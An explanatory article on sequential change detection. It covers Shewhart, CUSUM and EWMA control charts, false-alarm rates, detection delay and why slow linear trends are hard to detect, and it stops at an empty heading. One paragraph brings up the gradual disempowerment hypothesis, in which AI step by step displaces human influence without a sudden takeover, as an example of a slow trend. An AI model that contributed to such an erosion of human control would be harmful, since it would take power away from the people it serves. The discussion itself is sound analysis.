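# Sequential change detection and its power against slow trends

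## What does a change detector do, and how is it judged?

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with monitoring a stream of measurements and raising an alarm when the process behind them has changed. The stream might be the diameter of each bolt leaving a machine, a city's weekly count of flu cases or the load on a power line. Measurements vary even when the process stays the same, so statisticians start from a baseline, which is the level and spread of the measurements before any change. They measure departures from the baseline in units of σ (sigma), the standard deviation of a single measurement around it. If bolts average 10 mm with a σ of 0.02 mm, and the machine starts making bolts that average 10.01 mm, the mean has shifted by 0.5σ.

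Change detection began in factories, and Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924 at Bell Labs, whose engineers wanted more reliable telephone equipment. In *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) date the first efficient procedures to the 1950s and 1960s, after Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis, the statistics of deciding while data are still coming in. Like most of the literature, they assume an abrupt change, with the process normal up to one observation and abnormal from the next, whereas a slow drift has no single point where the process becomes abnormal.

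### Deciding while the data arrive

An analyst with a finished record can examine it all at once to determine whether anything changed, how often and when. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the offline setting in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*. In the online setting, observations arrive one at a time, and after each one the analyst must either let the process continue or stop and raise an alarm.

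The online task is harder for two reasons. First, the analyst cannot see later data, so a shift that looks obvious after fifty more points was only three slightly odd values at the time. Second, the analyst has to make the decision repeatedly. A test with a false alarm rate of one in a hundred is acceptable if used once, but an analyst who runs it every day on a process that never changes will raise between three and four false alarms a year on average.

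Control charting uses both settings in turn. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, describe the usual two phases. In Phase I the practitioner collects a run of observations in time order, studies them retrospectively, removes values traced to an identified fault, and estimates the mean and σ of the rest as a baseline. In Phase II the practitioner compares each new observation with the baseline as it arrives and investigates whenever the chart signals. Zwetsloot and her co-authors add a Phase 0, for choosing what to measure and how, and a Phase III, for checking from time to time that the baseline still fits. They also complain that researchers neglect Phase I, where most of the learning about a process happens.

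### The Shewhart chart and its false alarms

Shewhart's chart is the simplest Phase II detector. It has a centre line at the baseline mean and two control limits, usually 3σ above and below it. The practitioner plots each new observation and raises an alarm if it falls outside the limits, regardless of earlier observations.

Some observations will fall outside the limits by chance. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the probability that a normally distributed observation falls beyond 3σ as 0.00135 on each side, or 0.0027 in total. An alarm raised when the process has not changed is a false alarm. The run length is the number of observations from the start of monitoring to the first alarm, and its average when the process has not changed is the in-control average run length, or ARL<sub>0</sub>. A larger ARL<sub>0</sub> means fewer false alarms.

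For the Shewhart chart the ARL<sub>0</sub> takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance that a single observation falls outside the limits, and suppose the observations are independent. The first observation always uses up one step. With probability 1 − p it raises no alarm, and the chart, having no memory, is back where it started. So

$$\mathrm{ARL}_0 = 1 + (1-p)\,\mathrm{ARL}_0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \mathrm{ARL}_0 = \frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{0.0027} \approx 370.$$

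Run lengths of this kind vary widely around their average. They follow a geometric distribution, and *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) derives its standard deviation as √(1 − p)/p. With three-sigma limits, that is about 370, like the average. On a perfectly stable process, roughly a quarter of Shewhart charts will give a false alarm within the first 100 observations, and half will by observation 257.

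The figure of 370 also depends on assumptions about the data. For observations that may depend on one another in any way, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves only that the ARL<sub>0</sub> is at least 1/(2p) + 1/2, which here is about 186. Skewed data can also make false alarms more frequent. In NIST's example of counts from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009, or one false alarm in about 110 observations.

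Three-sigma limits have no special mathematical justification. NIST calls the underlying risk level "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to whoever would bear the consequences of a pointless search. How tolerable an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 370 is depends on how fast the data arrive. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that plots 30 sample means an hour, so 370 points cover 12.3 hours of production. The same chart would average one false alarm every 31 years on monthly data and every 370 years on yearly data. A yearly series doesn't need that much protection from false alarms, and the wide limits make the chart slower to detect real changes. Zwetsloot and her co-authors note that most research sets the ARL<sub>0</sub> at 200 or 370 out of habit, and they cite a study of dengue-carrying mosquitoes that set it at 10 years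 for yearly counts. On a Shewhart chart, an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 10 observations would mean limits at only ±1.645σ.

A tolerance for false alarms can be stated as an average run length, but Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, also describes a cap on the probability of any false alarm before a fixed date, and a stricter cap on the probability of one ever occurring. The Shewhart chart fails the stricter cap however wide its limits, because independent tests repeated forever are certain to signal eventually.

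### Detection delay and the price of speed

A detector that never raised an alarm would have a perfect false-alarm record, so detectors are also judged by their detection delay, the number of observations between the start of a change and the alarm. Like the run length, the delay is random, and it depends on when the change comes and on the noise just before it. Theorists therefore usually report the average delay for the least favourable time of change. They set a minimum ARL<sub>0</sub> and look for the rule that meets it with the smallest average delay, which is how *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) formulates the task.

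Improving one of these two measures tends to worsen the other. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky remark that the wish to detect a change quickly makes one "trigger-happy". Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the conflict with a simulated stream of normal observations whose standard deviation is 1. The mean is 0 for the first 500 observations and 0.1 from then on, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. They run a CUSUM chart on the stream, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change, which is two months for daily observations or one second at 60 observations a second. A lower threshold can shorten this delay, but with the threshold at 1 the chart raises a false alarm at observation 112, almost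 400 observations before the change.

This is one simulated stream, and its delay was shorter than average. Xie and colleagues' formula for the average delay at high thresholds gives 400 observations for a shift of 0.1 and a threshold of 2, but it overestimates the delay when the threshold is this low. A standard, more accurate approximation gives an average delay of about 250 observations if the running total is zero when the change occurs, and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of about 1,000. With a threshold of 1, the average delay falls to about 90, a little over a third as long, but the ARL<sub>0</sub> falls to about 190, which makes false alarms more than five times as frequent. The early false alarm was therefore not unusual. Any choice of threshold trades delay against false alarms, and only more informative data or a better rule can improve both.

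### Steps and trends

The change in that example is a step, in which the mean jumps to a new level and stays there. Zwetsloot and colleagues observe that most research on Phase II charts concerns sustained changes like this one. But a cutting tool wears down a little with every part it cuts, so the mean diameter changes gradually. The simplest model of a gradual change is a linear trend, or drift, in which the mean moves by the same small amount at every observation. That amount is the slope, δ, measured in σ per observation. With δ = 0.01, the mean has moved by 0.1σ after ten observations and by 1σ after a hundred.

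For a trend, the delay alone is a poor measure of a detector's performance, because the process keeps getting worse until the alarm. The delay should be reported with the shift at alarm, which is how far the mean has moved from the baseline when the alarm comes. For a linear trend, this is the slope times the delay. A delay of 100 observations is harmless if the mean has moved by 0.1σ in that time, but may be ruinous if it has moved by 5σ. How much movement matters depends on the process, and statistics alone cannot settle it. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, therefore build their method around a threshold of practical significance and treat smaller departures from the benchmark period as not worth detecting.

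Slow social change raises the same problem, because the trend may move a yearly or monthly indicator much less between two readings than ordinary fluctuation does. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes such a change, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. No single reading would look alarming.

A Shewhart chart performs badly on such a process because of how the chance of an alarm grows with the shift. Knoth's *xshewhartrunsrules.arl*, a documentation page for statistical software, reproduces the average run lengths that Champ and Woodall calculated in 1987 for three-sigma charts after a step change in the mean. The table compares some of them with the time a trend with δ = 0.01 takes to move the mean equally far.

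| Distance of the mean from the baseline | Average run length if the mean stays there | Observations for a trend of 0.01σ per observation to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 0 |
| 0.2σ | 308 | 20 |
| 1σ | 44 | 100 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 200 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 300 |

The chart catches a sudden jump of 3σ after two observations on average, which is hard to improve on. It barely responds to the early stages of a slow trend, shown near the top of the table. After the trend has run for 20 observations, the mean has shifted by 0.2σ, and the chance that the next point raises an alarm has risen only from 1 in 370 to 1 in 308. Nobody could tell such an alarm from a false one. The limits are 3σ from the original mean, so a point must still deviate by 2.8σ through noise alone to reach the nearer limit. The chance of an alarm at each point becomes appreciable only once the mean has moved by about 1σ.

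*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) calculates how a linear trend affects run lengths. Knoth, in *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl*, lists its results for a Shewhart chart with slightly wider limits, at ±3.069σ, which put the ARL<sub>0</sub> at about 465. With a slope of 0.1σ per observation, the alarm comes after 19 observations on average, when the mean has moved by 1.9σ. With a slope of 0.01σ, it takes about five times as long, 96 observations, and the mean has moved by nearly 1σ.

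At the gentlest slope in the list, 0.0056, the chart takes an average of 137 observations to signal, and the shift by then is only 0.77σ. In 137 observations, a chart with these limits has about a one in four chance of a false alarm even on a process with no trend. A good share of the early detections are therefore luck, so the smaller shift does not mean the chart is more sensitive.

The data contain more evidence of a change than the Shewhart chart uses. At observation 100 of the trend with δ = 0.01, the latest 50 observations average about 0.75σ above the baseline. The standard error of an average of 50 is σ/√50, or 0.14σ, so the gap is more than five standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. The Shewhart chart uses only one of those 50 values at a time and discards the rest. Xie and colleagues call this defect "information loss", and CUSUM and EWMA charts repair it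 by carrying past observations forward.

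## How do CUSUM and EWMA charts add up small deviations?

Let x be an observation's deviation from the baseline mean, in units of σ. The simplest way to use past observations is to add up their x values. While the mean stays at the baseline, the positive and negative values largely cancel. If the mean then steps up by 0.5σ, the sum grows by 0.5 per observation on average. After 40 observations, the sum is about 20 higher, although hardly any of the 40 looks unusual by itself.

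A running sum alone, however, makes a poor control chart because its variance grows with every observation, even on a stable process, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides. The sum of n independent observations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of √n, so a total of 10 is ordinary after 100 observations and a total of 100 is ordinary after 10,000. No fixed limit can separate this random variation from a real change. A CUSUM chart subtracts a small constant from each observation and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. An EWMA chart replaces the total with an average in which old observations gradually lose weight.

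### The CUSUM chart

The British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954. To watch for an increase in the mean, the analyst starts from C<sub>0</sub> = 0 and updates one number after each observation:

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + x_n - k).$$

The chart signals when C<sub>n</sub> exceeds a threshold h.

The reference value k keeps the total low while the process is stable. Since x then averages zero, each observation lowers the total by k on average until it reaches zero. After a step of size s, where s is larger than k, the total instead rises by an average of s − k per observation. Without the restart at zero, the total would fall far below zero during a long stable period, and the chart would take much longer to detect a later step.

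The threshold h sets the tolerance for false alarms. Bourazas reproduces an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985 for a chart watching one direction:

$$\mathrm{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the formula gives an ARL<sub>0</sub> of about 338. It also gives the average run length after a step of size s, with k − s in place of k. A smaller k subtracts less from the total at each observation, so the threshold h has to be higher to keep the same ARL<sub>0</sub>. For an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 370, Bourazas's table of exact values lists h = 4.1 at k = 0.5 and h = 10.7 at k = 0.1.

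To detect a fall in the mean, the analyst runs a mirror-image total that adds −x − k at each observation. Most users run both totals and act on whichever crosses h first. The false alarms of the two charts add up, so the combined ARL<sub>0</sub> is half that of either chart alone. An analyst concerned only with a fall can drop the upward total and double the ARL<sub>0</sub> at the same threshold.

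### Why k is half the step

The usual advice is to set k to half the step one wants to catch. The reason lies in the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are if a change has occurred than if it has not. For one normal observation, with a mean of 0 before the change and s after it, the logarithm of this ratio is

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_s(x)}{f_0(x)} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-s)^2}{2} = s\left(x - \frac{s}{2}\right).$$

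An observation therefore counts as evidence for the step only if it exceeds s/2, the midpoint between the two means, where the two bell curves cross. With k = s/2, the quantity x − k that the CUSUM adds up is the log-likelihood ratio divided by s. Dividing by s doesn't change the alarms as long as the threshold is also divided by s. Xie and colleagues used a simulated stream with a step of 0.1σ and a threshold of 2 in log-likelihood units. In units of σ, that threshold is h = 20, with k = 0.05.

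The restart at zero also has a meaning in these terms. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the sum of all the log-likelihood ratios since monitoring began. Before the change it falls by s²/2 per observation on average, and afterwards it rises at the same rate, so its lowest point roughly marks the moment of change. The natural measure of evidence is how far the sum has risen above its past minimum:

$$W_n = S_n - \min_{0\le j\le n} S_j.$$

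If the newest observation takes S to a new low, W is zero. Otherwise, the minimum stays the same and W changes by ℓ(x<sub>n</sub>). Together, the two cases give Page's recursion, W<sub>n</sub> = max(0, W<sub>n−1</sub> + ℓ(x<sub>n</sub>)).

Subtracting the past minimum is equivalent to trying every possible date for the change and keeping the one that fits best. The CUSUM does this while storing only one number. It also estimates that the change began at the observation after the total was last zero.

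### The EWMA chart

S. W. Roberts proposed the other chart in 1959. According to *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013), Roberts called it the geometric moving average, but most statisticians now know it as the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. It starts from z<sub>0</sub> = 0, and each new value mixes the latest observation with the previous average:

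$$z_n = \lambda x_n + (1-\lambda) z_{n-1}.$$

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast old observations lose weight. With λ = 0.2, the newest observation has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the next 12.8%, and an observation ten steps back about 2%. With λ = 1, the average is just the latest observation, so the chart is a Shewhart chart.

To place the limits, the analyst needs the spread of z on a stable process. The latest observation is independent of the previous average, so once the chart has been running for a while the variance V of z (in units of σ²) must satisfy

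$$V = \lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 V, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}.$$

The chart signals when z moves outside ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L is a multiplier like the 3 in three-sigma limits. For λ = 0.2 the square root is one third, the same as the standard error of a plain average of nine observations. For λ = 0.05 it is 0.16, equivalent to an average of 39. z varies less than this during the first few observations, so some versions of the chart start with narrower limits that widen as data come in.

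A small λ suits small steps because longer averaging suppresses more of the noise. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021), in *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*, compare EWMA charts that all have an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500. Lowering λ from 0.25 to 0.152 cuts the average run length from 170 to 128 observations for a step of 0.25σ, and from 47.5 to 34.6 for a step of 0.5σ. In these calculations, the step is present from the first observation, when the limits are narrowest, and the smaller λ gives a shorter average run length even for a step of 3σ. When the step occurs later, the larger λ detects large steps faster, and at 2σ the chart with λ = 0.25 is the fastest of the three compared.

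### A worked example

The table shows both charts over ten observations, in units of σ. The CUSUM is set up to detect an increase, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.86, so its limits are ±0.95.

| Observation | Value x | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
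| 7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.90 |

The first value, 0.2, is below k, so the CUSUM stays at zero instead of falling to −0.3. The second value is lower still, so the CUSUM stays at zero again. The third adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and every later value except the fifth raises the total, which passes 4 at the tenth observation. The EWMA climbs more smoothly and ends just under its limit. An eleventh value of 1.2 would take it over. The largest of the ten values is 1.6, so a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits would not have signaled.

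The CUSUM was last at zero at the second observation, which dates the change to the third. The eight values from the third onward have a mean of 1.03σ. Such a mean tends to overestimate the size of the change, because the chart stops when recent values have been high.

The two charts agree on these data when they are set to give false alarms equally often, so the CUSUM's earlier signal doesn't show that it is the faster chart. Knoth's software documentation page *xcusum.arl* lists an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 168 for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, from calculations that Lucas and Crosier published in 1982. The EWMA's ARL<sub>0</sub> is about 370. Raising the CUSUM's to 370 would take a threshold of about 4.77, which the total of 4.2 would not have reached. Lowering the EWMA's to 168 would narrow its limits to about ±0.85, and it would then also have signalled at the tenth observation.

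### How much faster are they for a step?

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the charts' average run lengths at similar values of ARL<sub>0</sub>, with the step present from the first observation.

| Size of step | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARL<sub>0</sub>) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
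| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 detect steps of 0.5σ and 1σ with about a quarter as many observations as the Shewhart chart, and they also give fewer false alarms. With limits widened to match their ARL<sub>0</sub> of 465, the Shewhart chart would need about 190 observations to detect a step of 0.5σ. This advantage disappears at 3σ, because one or two readings are enough to reveal a step that large. The CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 perform almost equally well.

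A single demonstration can make a CUSUM chart look faster than it is on average. Bourazas simulates ten samples of five observations each from a stable process and ten more after a step of 0.2σ. No sample mean crosses the Shewhart limits, while a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 5.6 signals at the third sample after the step. But by chance, the ten later samples lie about three times as far above the baseline as expected from a step of that size. By Siegmund's approximation, this chart would take about 22 samples on average to detect such a step.

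The choice of k has only a moderate effect on detection speed. Knoth's page gives an average run length of 74 for a step of 0.25σ with k = 0.5 and h = 4. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM with k = 0.125 and the same ARL<sub>0</sub> needs a threshold of about 9.4 and detects that step in about 55 observations. However, it responds more slowly to large steps. For a step of 2σ, the average rises from 3.3 observations to about 5.5. An analyst who doesn't know how large the step will be can run several CUSUMs with different values of k, but this causes more false alarms or requires higher thresholds.

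If the process may already have shifted when monitoring starts, the total can start at h/2 instead of zero, as Lucas and Crosier suggested. According to the textbook chapter, with h = 5 this head start cuts the average run length for a step of 1σ from 10.4 to 6.35, while the ARL<sub>0</sub> falls only from 465 to 430. The head start fades on a stable process, so it does little to speed up detection of a change that comes much later.

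All of these charts respond to changes in spread as well as in the mean. For an upward CUSUM with an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 200, Bourazas shows that a 0.25σ step in the mean shortens the average run length to 56, while doubling σ without changing the mean shortens it to 15. Someone investigating an alarm therefore has to check whether the mean has shifted or the measurements have become more variable.

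### In what sense is the CUSUM optimal?

Theorists have proved that, for a step, no rule with the same ARL<sub>0</sub> has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM. The American mathematician Gary Lorden proposed this measure of delay in 1971. In *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain that the worst case is taken over both the date of the change and the observations before it.

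Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest achievable one approaches 1 as the required ARL<sub>0</sub> grows. Both delays approach log(ARL<sub>0</sub>)/I, where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. For a step of size s in the mean of normal data, I is s²/2, so

$$\text{worst-case average delay} \approx \frac{2\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{s^2}.$$

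In 1986 George Moustakides removed the asymptotic condition and proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every ARL<sub>0</sub>.

In Lorden's formula, halving the step quadruples the delay, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed 4.6/s² observations. For a step of 1σ, that is fewer than five observations. Bourazas's table of thresholds is consistent with this. Raising the ARL<sub>0</sub> from 100 to 1,000 raises h from 2.85 to 5.07, and the climbing total needs about 4.4 more observations to reach the higher threshold. For a step of 0.1σ, the same reduction in false alarms can add up to 460 observations, or fewer if the ARL<sub>0</sub> is modest.

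Other charts are better by other criteria. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is the best rule for catching a change at the observation where it occurs. Bourazas points out that a one-sided Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, so it is optimal for a step of 6σ. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible dates of change, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest. In a comparison that Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite, Shiryaev–Roberts detected late changes faster than the CUSUM and early ones more slowly.

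The theorems also assume that the observations are independent, that the analyst knows their distribution both before and after the change, and that the change happens all at once and lasts. Lorden relaxed the requirement to know the size of the step. The analyst can instead search for the best-fitting size as well as the best-fitting date. The resulting chart is still asymptotically optimal, but it needs more computation and still models the change as a step. Early in a slow trend, the CUSUM subtracts more at each observation than the trend has added to the mean. With k = 0.5 and a trend of 0.01σ per observation, the mean stays below k for the first 50 observations, so the average observation still pulls the total towards zero.

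### Inertia

The CUSUM does well in the worst case because its total cannot fall below zero, so low readings before a step never leave the chart further from an alarm than it was when monitoring began. Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, show this by fixing the first observation at various values and introducing a step immediately afterwards. The CUSUM's average delay is the same for every first value up to k.

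An EWMA has no such floor, so noise can move the average to one side of the baseline, and a step in the other direction must first undo that movement. Statisticians call the resulting delay inertia. Ghasemian and Noorossana (2024) describe it as a chart showing statistical control when the process has already shifted.

The effect can be severe, as the EWMA in the worked example shows. Suppose chance has brought the average down to −0.9, just inside the lower limit, when the mean rises. The next observation would have to be 8.4σ above the baseline to trigger an immediate alarm, compared with 4.8σ if the average had been at zero. If the mean rises by 1σ, the EWMA needs about three observations just to return to the baseline. The example's CUSUM signals immediately for any observation more than 4.5σ above the baseline, whatever came before.

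Such bad starts are rare. On a stable process this EWMA is below −0.9 less than 1% of the time, so inertia adds little to the average delay. Knoth and Woodall's group find that for most conventional charts the average delay soon settles to a steady value as the date of change moves later. Excursions also fade. With λ = 0.2, an excursion halves in about three observations, so a trend that takes hundreds of observations to develop will easily outlast it. With λ = 0.01, halving takes 69 observations, and an excursion in the opposite direction to the trend seriously delays detection.

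The extreme case is a chart that plots the average of all observations since monitoring began. Knoth and colleagues report that these progressive mean charts are powerful if the change is present from the start but perform very badly if it comes later. If the mean rises by 1σ after 1,000 stable observations, the overall average has typically risen by only 0.09σ, or three standard errors, after another 100 observations. A CUSUM would have detected the shift in about ten.

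A common safeguard is to add Shewhart limits to a CUSUM or EWMA chart, so that one extreme reading raises an alarm whatever the accumulated total or average. Lucas proposed the combination for the CUSUM in 1982. The extra limits cause false alarms of their own, so they have to be somewhat wider than usual. They protect against large, sudden steps that inertia would otherwise hide, but they do little to detect a step of 0.5σ, which seldom produces an extreme reading.

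## How long does a slow trend go unnoticed, and what sets the limit?

Statisticians worked out how control charts respond to steps long before they did the same for trends. Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, found "virtually no literature" on detecting a gradual change while the data are still coming in, although plenty existed on gradual changes in finished records. But a few researchers had already calculated run lengths under a linear trend, and their tables show how far a slow trend typically gets before a chart signals.

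### Run lengths under a trend

F. F. Gan published run lengths for the EWMA chart in 1991, and Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduces them. The table below uses the chart with the longest memory of Gan's three (λ = 0.047, limits at ±0.403σ, ARL<sub>0</sub> of 500). The trend begins right after the first observation.

| Slope (σ per observation) | Average run length | Shift at alarm | Alarms due to chance (rough estimate) |
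|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.5σ | 3% |
| 0.01 | 52.7 | 0.53σ | 11% |
| 0.001 | 185 | 0.19σ | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 424 | 0.04σ | 85% |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 100% |

A slower trend goes unnoticed for longer, but the mean has moved less by the time the alarm comes. When the slope falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the delay grows about three and a half times and the shift at alarm falls to about a third. If harm depends only on the size of the shift, the slower trend is less dangerous.

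The last column shows why this reasoning fails for the slowest trends. Noise alone sets off this chart about once every 500 observations, so dividing the average run length by 500 roughly estimates the share of alarms that would have occurred without a trend. At a slope of 0.0001, that share is 85%. The trend has shortened the average wait only from 500 observations to 424, and by then the mean has moved about a tenth of the way to the limit.

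An investigator responding to such an alarm would find nothing, because the average of the latest 50 observations has a standard error of 0.14σ, more than three times the shift. The investigator would probably record a false alarm and would usually be right, even though the process is drifting.

The timing of an alarm is much more predictable for steeper trends than for false alarms. Knoth also lists Fahmy and Elsayed's 2006 simulation of an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 and a trend that starts at observation 51. At a slope of 0.1, the chart signals after 13 observations on average, and the listed standard errors imply that individual delays have a standard deviation of about 3. The same chart's false alarms come after 366 observations on average, with a standard deviation of about 360.

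At this slope, the detection delay depends little on when the trend starts. In a larger simulation on the same page, the average delay is 13.0 observations if the trend starts when monitoring does and 12.8 if it starts at observation 51.

### Which settings suit a slow trend?

In 2009, Zou, Liu and Wang compared several settings for charts that detect only increases and have an ARL<sub>0</sub> of about 1,730. Knoth reproduces their EWMA results alongside Gan's, and Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* gives the CUSUM results. The table shows average run lengths for the longest and shortest memories that Zou, Liu and Wang tried.

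| Slope | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | EWMA, λ = 0.231 | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 317 | 440 | 345 | 470 |
| 0.001 | 215 | 297 | 231 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 55.6 | 66.1 | 56.9 | 69.3 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 4.63 | 3.45 |

Small values of λ and k detect slow trends sooner than large values do, but they detect fast trends later. The crossover is at a slope of about 0.05, where all the charts need between 21 and 23 observations. The best setting depends on how far the mean has shifted by the time of the alarm. At a slope of 0.1 it has shifted by about 1.4σ, so the chart is in effect detecting a large change. At a slope of 0.001 it has shifted by only 0.2σ to 0.3σ, and detecting so small a change requires averaging over many observations.

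The CUSUM with k = 0.75 is poorly matched to a slow trend. At a slope of 0.001, the mean takes 750 observations to reach k, but the chart signals after 317 on average because the rising mean makes a chance run of high readings more likely to reach the threshold.

The length of a chart's memory matters more than the choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA, but memory helps less against a trend than against a step. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* includes EWMA charts with the same ARL<sub>0</sub> of 465 as its Shewhart chart. At a slope of 0.01, Knoth's list gives 54 observations to detection for the EWMA with λ = 0.133 and 96 for the Shewhart chart. At a slope of 0.1, it gives 13 and 19.

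The EWMA therefore needs a little over half as many observations as a Shewhart chart at the slower slope and about two thirds as many at the faster one. For a step of 0.5σ, charts with memory need only about a fifth as many as a Shewhart chart with the same ARL<sub>0</sub>. Memory helps less with a trend because, unlike a step, a trend keeps growing until even a chart without memory is almost certain to detect it.

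### The cube-root formula

Even with the best settings, a slope of 0.001 takes much longer to detect than a slope of 0.01. This limit comes from the data, and the likelihood ratio can be used to find it.

Suppose the mean has moved by μ, in units of σ. Each observation then adds μ²/2 on average to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the change. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, call the running total of these averages the growth function, g(n), where n counts observations since the change began. It measures how much information about the change the data have accumulated. They prove that, as false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable worst-case average delay approaches the value of n at which

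$$g(n) = \log(\mathrm{ARL}_0).$$

Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999) had already proved the same limit in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, for normal data whose information grows as a power of n, and a linear trend is one of their examples. The later paper nevertheless presents changes with an uneven flow of information as unexplored.

The logarithm of the ARL<sub>0</sub> appears because the likelihood ratio for any possible date of change averages exactly 1 when the process never changes, a property Liang and colleagues use in their proof. After each observation, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios for all possible dates. Each new observation brings one new candidate date, so on an unchanged process the sum grows by 1 per observation on average.

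A rule that signals when the sum reaches 500 therefore takes at least 500 observations on average to do so. The CUSUM signals when the largest single ratio reaches 500, which cannot happen sooner. A threshold of log(500) on the logarithm of the ratio thus guarantees an ARL<sub>0</sub> of at least 500. After a real change, the delay is roughly the time it takes to accumulate that much information in the data.

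For a step of size s, g(n) is ns²/2, which leads back to Lorden's formula. For a linear trend, the mean has moved by δi at the i-th observation, so

$$g(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(\delta i)^2}{2} \approx \frac{\delta^2 n^3}{6}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \approx \left(\frac{6\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This calculation applies the theorem of Liang and colleagues to a case outside their worked examples. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel had earlier reached the same cube root in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015), for a group of sensors that start to drift together.

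Information about a trend grows with the cube of the time since it began. Halfway to the alarm, the data have supplied only an eighth of the information required, compared with half for a step. A slow trend is therefore hard to distinguish from no change for a long time, but the evidence then builds quickly, which is why the delays in the simulation above cluster so tightly.

The shift at alarm is δ times the delay:

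$$\delta n \approx \bigl(6\,\delta\,\log(\mathrm{ARL}_0)\bigr)^{1/3}.$$

If the slope becomes ten times smaller, the delay grows by a factor of 10<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 4.6, and the shift at the time of the alarm falls to 0.46 of its previous size. For a step change, a tenfold reduction in size multiplies the delay by 100. The delay grows less for a trend because the shift keeps getting larger while the analyst waits.

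Cao and colleagues' simulations follow this scaling closely. The simulations have 100 streams, ten of which drift, and an ARL<sub>0</sub> of 5,000. The basic procedure takes 12.7 observations to detect the drift at a slope of 0.09 and 54.2 at a slope of 0.01, a ratio of 4.25. The formula predicts 4.33.

The cube root also limits how precisely anyone can date the start of a trend. Munk (2025), in *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression*, studies n observations spread over a fixed period. The smallest possible error in locating a jump is of the order of log(n)/n of the period, and for a change of slope it is of the order of the cube root of that fraction. With 1,000 observations, ignoring constants, the error is about 7 observations for a jump and 190 for a change of slope.

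### Where the formula goes wrong

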